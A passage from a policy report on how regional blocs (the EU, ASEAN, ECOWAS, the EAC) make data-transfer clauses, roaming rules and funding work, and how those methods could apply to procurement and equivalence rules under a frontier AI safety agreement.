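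### Contract clauses for everywhere else

Companies that send data to a country without an adequacy decision most often use the EU's standard contractual clauses, which the Commission last modernised in June 2021. Suppose a German retailer wants a call centre in Accra to handle its customer records:

1. The retailer needs a lawful reason to use the data at all, such as the customers' consent, because the clauses settle only the question of export.
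2. It assesses whether the call centre could keep its promises under Ghanaian law and practice.
3. Where surveillance law creates a risk, it adds technical protection such as encryption.
4. Both companies sign the Commission's text.

The call centre then owes the retailer these duties under the contract, even if Ghanaian law does not impose them. The clauses let a company in a state with weak data protection law win European customers without waiting for its parliament to act. They do much less for that state's own residents, because the contract covers only the data that came from Europe.

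The contract also cannot bind a police force or intelligence service, since neither has signed it. This is why step 2 requires an assessment, which leaves the exporter to make a difficult legal judgement. A multinational can pay lawyers in Accra for an opinion, but a small firm may sign without one.

ASEAN published model contract clauses in 2021, and it has a joint guide with the EU for companies that deal with both ASEAN's clauses and the EU's. The two approaches are similar, but the GDPR prohibits data exports that lack a legal basis, so a European company that exports data without the EU clauses or an alternative breaks the law. ASEAN has no regional data protection law, so only its members' national laws can require anyone to use the ASEAN clauses.

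The GDPR also allows certification as a basis for transfers. The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules, an international scheme, certify a company's own privacy practices, so a firm can qualify even if its country would not.

### What the transfer rules cost, and who checks

The Data Privacy Framework gives some indication of how companies see the costs of contract clauses, because American companies that join it can receive data without them. To join, a company certifies itself to the US Department of Commerce, publicly promises to follow the framework's principles and renews the certification every year. Google began to rely on the framework for some advertising transfers less than two months after the Commission's decision. When the advertising company StackAdapt joined in February 2026, it said one reason was that it would no longer need contract clauses. By November 2026 the framework had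 more than 3,700 participants, according to the Department of Commerce. Companies evidently prefer this simpler route, although these figures do not show how much the clauses cost them.

*Current Status of ASEAN Data Governance and Its Implications for the DEFA* finds that Southeast Asian countries' laws differ on sensitive data, individual rights and security measures, so a company active in several of these countries has to do extra compliance work in each. A shared contract cannot remove these differences, because the national laws still apply.

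Compliance checks depend largely on complaints, so the system misses any misuse that nobody notices. Under the American framework, people who think a company has misused their data complain first to the company, and can then go to an independent dispute body and to binding arbitration. According to the official who runs the framework, only fairly serious misconduct reaches the FTC. He meant this to show that the system does not rely too heavily on the agency, but it also means that the public regulator sees few cases.

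Contract clauses have a similar weakness. A European data protection authority can pursue the German retailer but has no inspectors in Accra. The retailer could sue the call centre but has little reason to look for breaches that would embarrass it too. The clauses probably work best as a written standard that a court or regulator can apply after a leak becomes public.

### Europe's pull on other countries' laws

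The Brussels effect, the influence of the EU's market on foreign law, is visible in Kenya, which has negotiated with the EU for a status that depends on meeting European criteria. West African states also have duties similar to European ones, since the 2010 ECOWAS data act requires each to set up a data protection authority.

Market access probably doesn't fully explain why data protection laws in Africa and ASEAN resemble European law. The Commission issued its first adequacy decisions in July 2000, and 26 years later no African or ASEAN state has one, so governments there that copied European law to gain free data transfers have not yet received them. Some of the similarity probably comes from drafting help, because the European Commission supported the project that wrote southern Africa's model law on data protection.

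Other markets also have some influence beyond their borders. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN's New Digital Architecture Means for Canada*, Canadian firms in Southeast Asia can expect to work under rules shaped by ASEAN's new digital agreement, although Canada is not a party to it.

Critics object that the EU exports rules to countries that had no part in making them. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, argue that governments do not need identical rules, because different tools can have the same effect. They analysed 327 policy documents on AI from APEC, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20, using a language model for the initial coding and checking the quotations by hand. They found, for example, that to reduce bias in AI the EU relies on legal compliance, while ASEAN relies on voluntary standards and notices to users. The AU describes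 data sovereignty as a defence against "digital colonialism", while APEC promotes the free movement of data for trade.

The study is good evidence of what these organisations want, but weak evidence that the different tools work equally well, since a ministerial declaration cannot show whether a voluntary standard reduced bias in credit scoring.

The EU formally accepts part of the critics' argument, because the adequacy test is based on the effect of a country's rules rather than their wording. It is much less flexible about institutions, because the requirement of an independent authority comes from the EU's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights. EU governments can change the treaties only by unanimous agreement, and Kenya has no vote. Kenyans may still benefit from an authority that can stand up to their own ministries, so a rule made abroad is not necessarily bad for the country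 that adopts it. The criticism is strongest where the rule costs a poor state a great deal and mainly protects people elsewhere.

### ASEAN's digital economy agreement

ASEAN members signed their Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Manila on 14 November 2026, after more than three years of negotiations. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) describes it as the bloc's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy. It sets common rules on subjects including cross-border data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI. Singapore's trade ministry says it enters into force 180 days after signing, which would be 13 May 2027, and it replaces a 2019 agreement on electronic commerce.

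ASEAN's members are not all ready to open their data flows at once, and Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said the region's digital economy agreement reflects these differences. He said countries ready to allow transfers in a particular sector could begin together, with safeguards for privacy, business secrets and national security, and others could join later (CNA, *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact*, 2026).

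Data was among the harder subjects in the negotiation of ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reports that negotiators had largely settled the provisions on AI by October 2025, but were still discussing data flows and personal data protection. In June 2026, before the text was public, techUK's *ASEAN concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)*, republished by Wired-Gov, reported that the agreement would ban import duties on digital transmissions. techUK expected it to ban only "unnecessary" data localisation, meaning rules that keep data on servers inside a country. The effect of that ban would depend largely on who decides what is necessary. The OECD's *Maximising the benefits of cross-border data flow regulation* holds that progress will also need coordinated reforms of national law.

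Forecasts of the agreement's economic effect vary widely. Nuval (2026), in *Newly inked ASEAN agreement promises 'more seamless, secure, interconnected' digital market*, repeats a projection that the region's digital economy will reach $2 trillion by 2030. Cepeda cites a report by Google, Temasek and Bain & Company that forecasts $368 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion by 2035. To grow from $368 billion to $2 trillion in four years, the digital economy would have to expand by about 53% a year. The two forecasts may define the digital economy differently, but the lower one is the safer guide to ASEAN's bargaining power with foreign technology companies.

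### Could a bloc accept another country's AI safety regime?

An African or Southeast Asian bloc could adapt the adequacy test to frontier AI. Its officials would assess whether a country requires developers to test for dangerous abilities before release and to report serious incidents. They would also check whether an independent supervisor has enough staff and power to enforce these requirements, and whether the country shares warnings with others. Only a handful of countries have frontier developers, so the officials would have few regimes to study, and each finding would cover every new model from the country assessed.

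An equivalence finding would have to take effect differently for AI than for data, however. The EU can enforce its transfer rules because the company sending the data is usually under its jurisdiction. An AI developer can serve users in a bloc without going through a local company, so the bloc would have to apply its finding to the local organisations that use models. For example, it could let hospitals, banks and ministries buy only from developers under an accepted regime. This would not affect people who use a chatbot on their phones.

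The EU's AI Act would be the obvious regime to accept as equivalent first, since its duties on general-purpose models apply to any developer that sells in the EU, wherever it is based. Accepting the United States would be much harder, because it had no federal law on such models when Faveri and colleagues reviewed its rules in 2025. Under an arrangement like the Data Privacy Framework, American developers could publicly promise to follow a set of safety rules and renew the promise each year, and the FTC could pursue those that broke it. But a Kenyan ministry would then depend on an agency whose members the president can now dismiss at will.

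Commercial pressure is a more general danger. The European Commission has decided three times that the United States protects personal data adequately, and the EU's Court of Justice struck down two of those decisions. Governments in Africa and Southeast Asia need American and Chinese technology more than the United States and China need their markets, so they would find it even harder to refuse recognition, and no court like the EU's would overrule them.

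Members of an AI safety agreement could make every equivalence finding expire after a year unless they vote to renew it, so that a doubtful regime would lose its status without anyone having to denounce it. At the rate METR measured, AI time horizons would double about 13 times in the four years that the EU allows between reviews of its adequacy decisions.

### Shared clauses for buying AI

Contract clauses would ask less of a weak state than an equivalence decision, because officials would not need to judge a foreign legal system. A regional body could write one set of terms for every public purchase of an AI service, and require the supplier to:

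- hand over the developer's safety report, and any outside evaluation that it is free to share;
- report serious incidents involving the model, wherever they happen, within a fixed number of days;
- give notice before it replaces the model or changes its safeguards, and keep the old version available for a time;
- name someone who will answer the buyer's technical questions;
- obtain the same promises from the developer, if the supplier is only reselling the model.

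The last duty is essential because a ministry will often buy through a local reseller or cloud provider, which cannot give notice of changes the developer has not told it about. Notice of new versions would also fill a gap in reliance, because the supplier would have to tell the ministry when a hosted model was no longer the version a safety institute had tested.

Telecoms regulators could extend the clauses beyond government. Mobile operators in ECOWAS states need individual licences, so a regulator could require any operator that offers its customers a chatbot to buy it under these clauses. A cloud provider that wants public contracts could sign the clauses once for all its government customers. The Asian Business Law Institute (2025) drafted a framework on cross-border cloud computing for ASEAN, covering data flows and the protection of exported data. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed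 it in January 2026, and it could be a model for clauses on AI.

Developers would have some reason to accept the clauses. Those that signed the Paris Call have already promised to disclose known risks, so a duty to hand over a report should add little burden. A common text would also save them from negotiating separately with dozens of governments. To persuade Google and Meta, which did not sign, regional buyers would need to jointly refuse contracts without the clauses, and some would be tempted to accept a cheaper offer that omitted them.

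The buyer would be the main enforcer. It could withhold payment or end the contract if a notice did not arrive, and it could spot a missing notice without expertise in AI. Suing would be harder, since a Burundian ministry could easily spend more on a case in California than the contract was worth. The clauses should therefore provide for a nearby court or inexpensive arbitration, and let any public buyer in the region rely on a breach that another has proved. A telecoms regulator could fine the operator it licenses, and the developer's home regulator might act against a false public promise.

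Patients or customers could enforce the terms only if the contract or national law gave them that right. A company that hid an incident would probably escape enforcement until a leak or a journalist exposed it, as happens under the data clauses.

Shared contract clauses do not bind people who download open weights, because they sign nothing with the ministry. The developer usually does not know who has a copy, so it cannot notify them. A licence attached to the files can forbid certain uses, but it gives a government no contract to enforce. Shared clauses can still bind a company that hosts an open model for a public body. The company could promise to run a named version, check its digital fingerprint and pass on published warnings.

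Applied to the tasks and differences of a frontier agreement, the two methods compare like this:

| Task or difference | Equivalence decision | Shared contract clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Know the models | Little: it covers countries, not individual models. | Yes, for models that public bodies and licensed firms buy. |
| Judge the risks | Partly: it judges the supervision abroad, and needs specialists. | Partly: they bring in reports, which someone must still read. |
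| Set conditions or refuse | Partly: it can limit which models local institutions use. | Yes, as conditions of purchase. |
| Share warnings | Only if the finding requires it. | Yes, if buyers pass the notices on. |
| Host no evasion | Partly: a careless host could lose its status. | No. |
| No customs post | No help with private use of websites or copies. | No help with private use, some with open models hosted for public bodies. |
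| Distant developers | Only through the local organisations that buy from them. | Only those that want the contracts. |
| Rapid new versions | Yes, if reviews are frequent. | Yes: each change brings a notice. |
| Harm without approval | No. | No. |

ASEAN could try the clauses fairly soon. Singapore, which chairs the bloc in 2027, plans to invest in shared governance toolkits and bring members' approaches to AI closer together, according to *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026). A procurement template would fit such a toolkit. It would also suit the new digital agreement's staggered approach, because Singapore and Malaysia could begin using the terms while Laos and Timor-Leste trained officials to read the reports.

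## Enforcement, funding and withdrawal

Most regional rules work only if each government passes a law or polices its own companies. A ministry that buys AI under shared contract clauses can stop paying a supplier that breaks them, but governments have no similar leverage over one another. Blocs have tried lawsuits, sanctions, peer pressure and public reports to make reluctant members act. They also have to fund this work and deal with members that leave.

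### How blocs treat a government that breaks a rule

The EU has the strongest procedure. The European Commission writes to the government, which usually has two months to reply, and then sends a formal opinion with a deadline. If the government still does not comply, the Commission sues it in the Court of Justice. A state that ignores the judgment faces a second case and a fine, but a state that has failed to transpose a directive into national law can be fined in the first case. In March 2024 the court fined five states that had missed a December 2020 deadline for a common telecoms code. Ireland's fine was €4.5 million. The fines took more than three years, which is slow for such a clear failure, but governments settle most cases before judgment, partly because they know a fine can follow.

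ECOWAS also has a court, and its Commission can sue a state that breaks community law. Most cases, though, come from people who allege human rights abuses, and a company harmed by a neighbour's failure to apply a telecoms rule has no simple way to bring a case. The ECOWAS treaty allows sanctions such as suspending a state's voting rights or new loans to it, but ECOWAS has kept its harshest measures for coups. After the July 2023 coup in Niger, it closed borders and froze the country's assets. It has no similar record of punishing states that ignore its telecoms or medicines rules.

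ASEAN relies on peer pressure to enforce its agreements. Under its charter, serious breaches go to the leaders' summit, which decides by consensus, so the government at fault can probably block a penalty. Members have a procedure for trade disputes, but when the Philippines objected to Thailand's treatment of imported cigarettes in 2008, it took the case to the World Trade Organization instead.

The AU mostly asks its members to report. It has scored them every two years on farming goals their leaders set in 2014. The first review found 20 countries on track, the second four, the third one and the fourth none. The pass mark rose each time, which explains some of the decline, but publishing the scores evidently did not get many governments to meet the goals.

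### Roaming prices in the EU and West Africa

Mobile roaming is a good test of enforcement because anyone can check compliance by looking at prices. When travellers use their phones abroad, their home operator buys service from a foreign network at a wholesale price and charges them a retail price. A national regulator controls only the wholesale price that its own networks charge foreign operators. According to *East Africa One Network Area roaming initiative* (Horvitz and Forge, 2016), if it lowers that price alone, its companies lose money and foreign travellers benefit. Each government therefore wants its neighbours to act too, and has some reason to let them go first.

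In 2007, the EU capped the price travellers paid to call home at 49 cents a minute before tax, and it lowered its caps in steps over the next ten years. Since 15 June 2017, it has banned operators from adding surcharges to calls, texts or data when customers travel within the European Economic Area. In the first year of the ban, travellers used about five times as much data and made about two and a half times as many calls.

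The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document on the review of the roaming market* (2025) describes two safeguards for operators. They can charge extra when someone in effect lives abroad on a cheap foreign contract, and they can apply for an exemption if their roaming losses reach 3% of their domestic profits. The Commission found no major effect on domestic markets. Although it was reviewing its own policy, the finding is plausible because operators had years to adjust. EU lawmakers have extended the roaming rules to June 2032.

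West African regulators began with a voluntary roaming agreement, signed in Abidjan in November 2016. *Intégration Régionale, Cas du « Free Roaming » et du règlement CEDEAO* (Fofana, 2019) reports that between April 2017 and May 2018, visitors to Côte d'Ivoire from the other participating countries made over 40% more calls and received nearly seven times as many. Ivorians travelling in those countries made twice as many calls and received almost 21 times as many. Incoming calls grew most because they had become free, although Côte d'Ivoire at first limited free calls to ten minutes a day. Fofana works for the Ivorian regulator, which had promoted the agreement, but the regulator's support for it cannot explain increases this large.

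ECOWAS ministers adopted a binding regulation on mobile roaming on 16 December 2017. It makes incoming calls free for the first 30 consecutive days abroad, caps the price of outgoing calls and texts, and makes national regulators responsible for monitoring operators. ITU's *Regional roaming initiatives* (2023) reports that nine of the 15 members had partly applied it by March 2021. Regulators responded by setting a new deadline three months later.

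ITU's *Initiative régionale sur l'itinérance mobile internationale* (2025) gives the members an average progress score of 47%. Half of the score covers preparation, such as removing taxes on incoming calls, publishing the regulation and setting up a committee against fraud. The other half, on which the average was only 13%, covers agreements with other members' operators and the services actually open to travellers.

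| State, February 2025 | Overall score | Agreements and services in place | Partner states signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire | 63% | 41% | 6 |
| The Gambia | 61% | 22% | 3 |
| Mali | 57% | 13% | 3 |
| Togo | 56% | 27% | 4 |
| Senegal | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| Nigeria | 43% | 0% | 0 |
| Burkina Faso | 39% | 7% | 1 |
| Niger | 14% | 0% | 0 |

Senegal could score 50% without making calls cheaper for any traveller. Progress reports under an AI agreement would have the same problem if they counted national strategies and contact points.

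Although the regulation was meant to apply directly, ECOWAS states have carried it out through agreements between pairs of countries. Of the 105 possible pairs among the 15 members, 14 had signed. Progress has since sped up. In February 2026, ECOWAS announced that over half of its members had put at least one agreement into effect (ECOWAS, 2026). Senegal opened free roaming with Togo and Benin in April (Financial Afrik, *Le Sénégal, le Togo et le Bénin font tomber les frontières télécoms*, 2026), and Liberia followed in July with Ghana, Sierra Leone and The Gambia (allAfrica, *Liberia Launches Free Roaming Service With Ghana, Sierra Leone and the Gambia*, 2026). At a June workshop on a revised regulation, officials still judged agreements between pairs of regulators the most practical method because national prices differ so much (ECOWAS, 2026).

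### East Africa's One Network Area

East Africa started earlier, with fewer states. In May 2014, leaders of countries on the Northern Corridor, a trade route inland from the Kenyan coast, agreed to create a One Network Area by the end of the year. Regulators then collected the prices that operators charged one another. The lowest freely negotiated wholesale rates averaged 5.9 cents a minute before government surcharges, and the highest averaged 40 cents, a gap far too wide to result from differences in cost. The EAC's governments capped wholesale rates at 7 cents and retail rates at 10 cents, made incoming calls free and removed surcharges on regional calls.

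Kenya and Rwanda began in October 2014, and Uganda and South Sudan in January 2015. Horvitz and Forge found that traffic between Kenya and Rwanda rose from about 10,000 minutes a day to nearly 25,000 within a week. Within about a year, cross-border calls had tripled in Kenya and Uganda and grown almost fivefold in Rwanda. Some of this growth came from fraud using "SIM boxes", which pass international calls through local SIM cards so that they look like cheap regional calls. The caps made this fraud more profitable.

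Tanzania and Burundi stayed out of the One Network Area for years, although the East African Community treaty makes ministers' decisions binding. The EastAfrican's *Tanzania joins One Network Area for lower cross-border call tariffs* (2021) explains that neither belonged to the Northern Corridor group and that Tanzania's membership of the Southern African Development Community also influenced its decision. Tanzania announced in 2021 that it was joining but did not take part until July 2023, according to *Enhancing Connectivity in East Africa*, published by the German development agency GIZ. Burundi joined in August 2024.

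Prices and call volumes changed quickly once they joined. Mwanaspoti's *Kenyans' calls to Burundi rise exponentially after one network area entry* reports that calls from Kenya to Kenyan phones in Burundi rose from 849 minutes to 1.2 million in the three months to September 2024. The Citizen's *Cheaper roaming across East Africa could unlock new opportunities for SMEs* (2025) reports that the average price of a call from Tanzania to the rest of the bloc fell by 61% between March and June 2025, to about 248 shillings (roughly ten US cents) a minute. It also links lower prices to growth in Tanzania's international calls from nine million minutes to 156 million, but that growth took four years, so a price cut in one quarter cannot explain most of it.

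Compliance is still incomplete. Congo and Somalia have not joined, and some operators in participating countries do not take part, according to allAfrica's *EAC Seeks Regional Framework to Monitor Roaming Charges* (2026). People Daily's *Ruto calls for East African telecom harmonisation to cut call rates* (2026) reports that Kenya's president, William Ruto, complained in May 2026 that a call to Tanzania still counted as foreign.

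Zawya's *East African Community roaming network hurt as telecoms defy price caps* accuses three operators of charging more than the cap, which it gives as 7 cents a minute, the wholesale cap in 2014. Under the retail cap of 10 cents, Vodacom Tanzania's 9.6 cents and MTN Rwanda's 8.2 cents would be legal, and only Yas in Tanzania, at up to 29 cents, would clearly exceed it. Customers have little chance of enforcing a cap if journalists and regulators cannot easily agree on which one applies.

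### Why governments and operators delayed

Airtel Rwanda's roaming prices show why an operator might resist. In the New Times article that allAfrica republished, one of its managers said that the retail price had fallen from $3 to 10 cents, and the wholesale price from up to 50 cents to 4 cents. The margin therefore fell from about $2.50 to 6 cents, so the company would need about 42 times as many minutes to earn the same. But roaming is a small part of operators' business. At the only operator that gave Horvitz and Forge its figures, roaming's share of revenue fell from 1.34% in 2014 to 1.10% in 2015.

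Governments may have found their own losses harder to accept. In June 2013 Uganda, Tanzania, Rwanda and Burundi introduced levies of 7 to 13 Kenyan shillings a minute on calls by Kenyans, according to Business Daily's *Kenyans make more calls in EAC bloc after rates cut*. Horvitz and Forge cite a contractor's claim to have collected $1 billion in telecoms surcharges for African governments in five years. Finance ministries therefore had a direct interest in high prices, and the telecoms ministers who signed regional agreements could not always overrule them.

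Tax remains a problem for regional call rates. In August 2024 a call from Kenya to the United States cost 5.5 shillings a minute, while a call to Rwanda, the cheapest neighbour to call, cost 7. Mwanaspoti's *Why one network area is yet to ease EAC call rates* lists differing taxes among the causes. The EAC's *Making Mobile Roaming Easier in East Africa* (2026) adds uneven enforcement and some governments' requirement that all international calls pass through state-controlled gateways.

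Fines on governments explain only part of the difference between the EU and the two African blocs. The EU's rule applied directly to operators, lowered prices gradually and protected companies that lost heavily. African governments also had to give up tax revenue, and they had fewer staff to check what operators charged.

### Who pays for shared regulation

This checking needs funding every year. Regional regulators get their money mainly from company fees, member contributions and donor grants.

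Fees are a steady source of funding, but they can turn national regulators against joint work. Many African medicines authorities depend heavily on application fees. If a joint review replaced the national one, an authority would lose the fee but still have to pay its staff. The EAC scheme avoids this by having companies pay every national fee after the joint review, which helps to preserve the slow national step. In the EU, EMA charges the company and pays the national regulators that do the assessment, so they earn more by taking part.

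Regional bodies that depend on members' contributions usually stay small. ASEAN's members pay equal shares of its secretariat's budget, so what Laos can afford largely limits the total. ECOWAS has a better source of funds, a 0.5% levy that its members collect on imports from outside the bloc, although governments do not always pass the money on.

Donors fill many of the funding gaps. The World Bank paid for ECOWAS's review of its roaming regulation. It also supported the study behind the EAC's planned new roaming framework, according to Burundi Times' *EAC seeks new regional roaming framework after earlier reforms fall short*. Fixed-term grants suit projects like these, which produce documents, better than they suit monitoring, which needs salaries for as long as the rule exists. Francine Rutazana, a member of the East African Legislative Assembly, said in November 2026 that the EAC still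 had no regional framework for monitoring compliance with the One Network Area.

Dependence on grants became a serious problem in 2025. The United States, long WHO's largest donor, gave notice in January that it would leave, and left a year later. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. Its medicines assessment department lost staff because of the donor cuts. The department still helped national regulators to register products in 2025, but many of those registrations probably relied on assessments it had finished earlier. The loss of assessors will probably do its damage later, when small regulators have fewer new assessments to rely on.

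The EAC's medicines scheme was supposed to run on fees and members' contributions after its first five years, but it still depended on donors long afterwards. An AI agreement should therefore fund its basic tasks, such as receiving incident reports and keeping a register of data centres, from members' contributions, and use grants only for additional work.

### What happened when three states left ECOWAS

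Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, all under military rule, announced in January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS, and formally left on 29 January 2025 after the year's notice that the treaty requires. They objected mainly to the sanctions ECOWAS had imposed after their coups. ECOWAS had enforced its rule on constitutional government so harshly that it lost three members from all its other schemes as well.

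Roaming cooperation with the states that left ECOWAS has survived surprisingly well. Mali had signed agreements with Togo and Benin in December 2023, according to ARCEP Togo's *Signature de protocoles d'accord bilatéral de free roaming* (2023). Burkina Faso had an agreement with only one ECOWAS state before it left, and signed a new one with Togo on 18 April 2025, less than three months after leaving. Roaming charges between the two countries were to end on 30 May, according to ARCEP Togo's *Signature d'un protocole de free roaming* (2025).

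Telecoms regulators from the three states that left ECOWAS still meet with those from the 12 that remain. Financial Afrik reported in April 2026 that the West African assembly of telecoms regulators included both groups and Mauritania. The three states also still belong to WAEMU, a currency union whose telecoms directives bind them.

However, their neighbours now have less legal recourse against them. If Burkina Faso raised its prices again, Togo could end their agreement but could not appeal to the ECOWAS Commission. There are no published call figures to show how well the new agreement works.

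After the United Kingdom left the EU, British operators no longer had to follow its roaming rules, and by mid-2022 EE, Vodafone and Three had brought back daily charges of about £2 for many customers. The EU's rule worked better than West Africa's while it applied, but its protection ended with membership. West Africa's agreements between pairs of states spread slowly but did not depend on membership of the West African bloc.

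An AI agreement could combine the two approaches by letting a state leave the political body but keep its seat in a technical network. It could also require a year's notice, during which the departing state would have to keep reporting incidents and large data centres. A government in a hurry might ignore the reporting duty, but the other members would at least have time to prepare.

### What an AI agreement could offer

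Regulators had advantages with roaming that they would not have with AI. Voters could see the benefit on their phone bills, and every operator held a national licence. Yet the ECOWAS regulation was more than eight years old when the bloc reported that over half of its members had a working agreement with at least one neighbour. A government without frontier developers would earn no visible revenue by reporting incidents or registering data centres. Voters might never know if an AI agreement prevented a disaster, so it would need to offer these governments a more immediate benefit.

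Access to models is a weak incentive to join, because companies already sell access almost everywhere. To make it a stronger one, developers would have to turn away customers in countries outside the agreement. This would hurt ordinary users, many of whom would switch to open-weight models that nobody supervises.

*Access to computing* is a more promising means of enforcement because it is scarce and members can withhold it. Participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of graphics processors, which could be open only to states that register their large data centres and report incidents. The pools would also bring powerful chips to countries with few inspectors, so whoever runs them should keep records of who trains what.

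Technical help is easier to arrange. On 16 November 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, offered ASEAN a digital package that includes work on AI safety standards. The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026) notes that he gave little detail about funding. A government could accept training and then ignore the agreement, but its trained officials could still read a safety report or answer a warning. Such help is worth giving even when it does little to improve compliance, provided that someone pays the officials after the training ends.

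*Excluding states that shelter evaders* could work if membership were worth keeping. Members could suspend such a state from the computing pool, and countries that make chips could refuse to supply it, as under the proposal to certify whole jurisdictions. The experience with ECOWAS suggests that going further would be risky. If a country also lost its trade and travel rights in a dispute over one data centre, its government might leave the agreement, and the remaining members would no longer be able to monitor the country they most needed to watch.

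Chip controls are also politically difficult. The Queenslander reports that Australia, Japan, Israel and the United Kingdom have joined a US-led declaration on AI supply chains, which China currently dominates. If an AI safety agreement relied on the same countries to punish evasion, many African and Southeast Asian governments would see the penalty as a demand to choose between the United States and China.

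Roaming agreements suggest a milder penalty. Travellers from a country that has not signed don't get the cheap calls, so nobody has to vote for a punishment. Members of an AI agreement could likewise share full test reports and computing power only with governments that met their duties. They should still send urgent warnings to everyone, since keeping a country ignorant of a dangerous model would endanger its neighbours too.

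### Can a bloc make developers listen?

Supporters of regional negotiation argue that a developer can ignore Togo but not the whole of West Africa. Segun and colleagues want the AU to coordinate African positions so that they have more influence globally. In a hypothetical case, a developer earns $3 million a year in one large country and $300,000 in each of 11 small ones, and meeting a set of safety conditions costs $1 million a year. The developer would lose money by meeting the conditions for one small country alone, but not if all 11, which together bring in $3.3 million, shared the same conditions.

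| Who sets the conditions | Developer's yearly profit there | Worth meeting conditions that cost $1 million? | Worth it at $4 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small country | $0.3 million | No | No |
| Eleven small countries | $3.3 million | Yes | No |
| The large country | $3 million | Yes | No |
| All twelve | $6.3 million | Yes | Yes |

Small countries in a bloc gain the most from acting together. A large member can impose modest conditions alone, so it has less reason to accept a common position, but the bloc cannot obtain demanding conditions without it. This is a difficulty in Africa, where Nigeria had no roaming agreement with any ECOWAS state in February 2025 and South Africa has stayed out of the African Medicines Agency.

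Sceptics reply that developers can leave a market or, more easily, ignore its rules. The table is based on the assumption that governments can cut off a developer's income, which is doubtful when customers can pay a foreign website. Large markets have sometimes made developers comply. Italy's data protection authority, enforcing the EU's data law, restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service four weeks later after making changes. But even the EU cannot always get the product it wants on its own terms. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from the EU, saying that the rules were too unpredictable.

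Nigeria's experience is evidence both for and against blocking a company to enforce rules. The government blocked Twitter for seven months from June 2021 and said that the company had then accepted its conditions, which included registering locally and paying tax. Many Nigerians evaded the block, and others lost customers. Segun and colleagues write that the government also sought a way to delete posts it disliked. A regional bloc with power over AI companies could use that power to censor as well as to protect, so its demands should be public and limited to safety.

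Sceptics are mostly right that a regional bloc cannot enforce rules on private use of AI. It has more influence over sales to governments, banks and telephone companies, because it can offer a large contract and local regulators can enforce the terms. A bloc would have the most influence if it negotiated over these purchases instead of threatening a ban it could not enforce.

On the tasks and differences of a frontier agreement, pressure on governments and joint bargaining with developers do as follows:

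| Task or difference | Pressure on member governments | Rewards and joint bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Know the models | No. | Partly: a large buyer can demand safety documents. |
| Judge the risks | No. | Partly: members can bargain for training and tests in their languages. |
| Set conditions or refuse | Partly: it discourages neighbours from undercutting a common condition. | Yes for large purchases, if the biggest members take part. |
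| Share warnings | Weak: a hidden incident is hard to prove. | Partly: the agreement can pay for contact points. |
| Host no evasion | Partly, if the state values its membership. | Partly: shared computing gives a government something to lose. |
| No customs post | No. | No help with private use or downloaded copies. |
| Distant developers | No: it reaches governments, not companies. | Only those that want the bloc's contracts. |
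| Rapid new versions | Poor: even EU cases take years. | Good, if the terms cover every new version. |
| Harm without approval | No. | Little: a bloc can lobby the developers' governments but not compel them. |

A small group could start the bargaining, as Kenya and Rwanda did with roaming, and let others join when they saw lower prices or better terms. This would work for joint purchases, since the first members would benefit even if nobody followed, but much less well for the ban on sheltering developers who evade the rules, because a developer needs only one lax country that has not joined.
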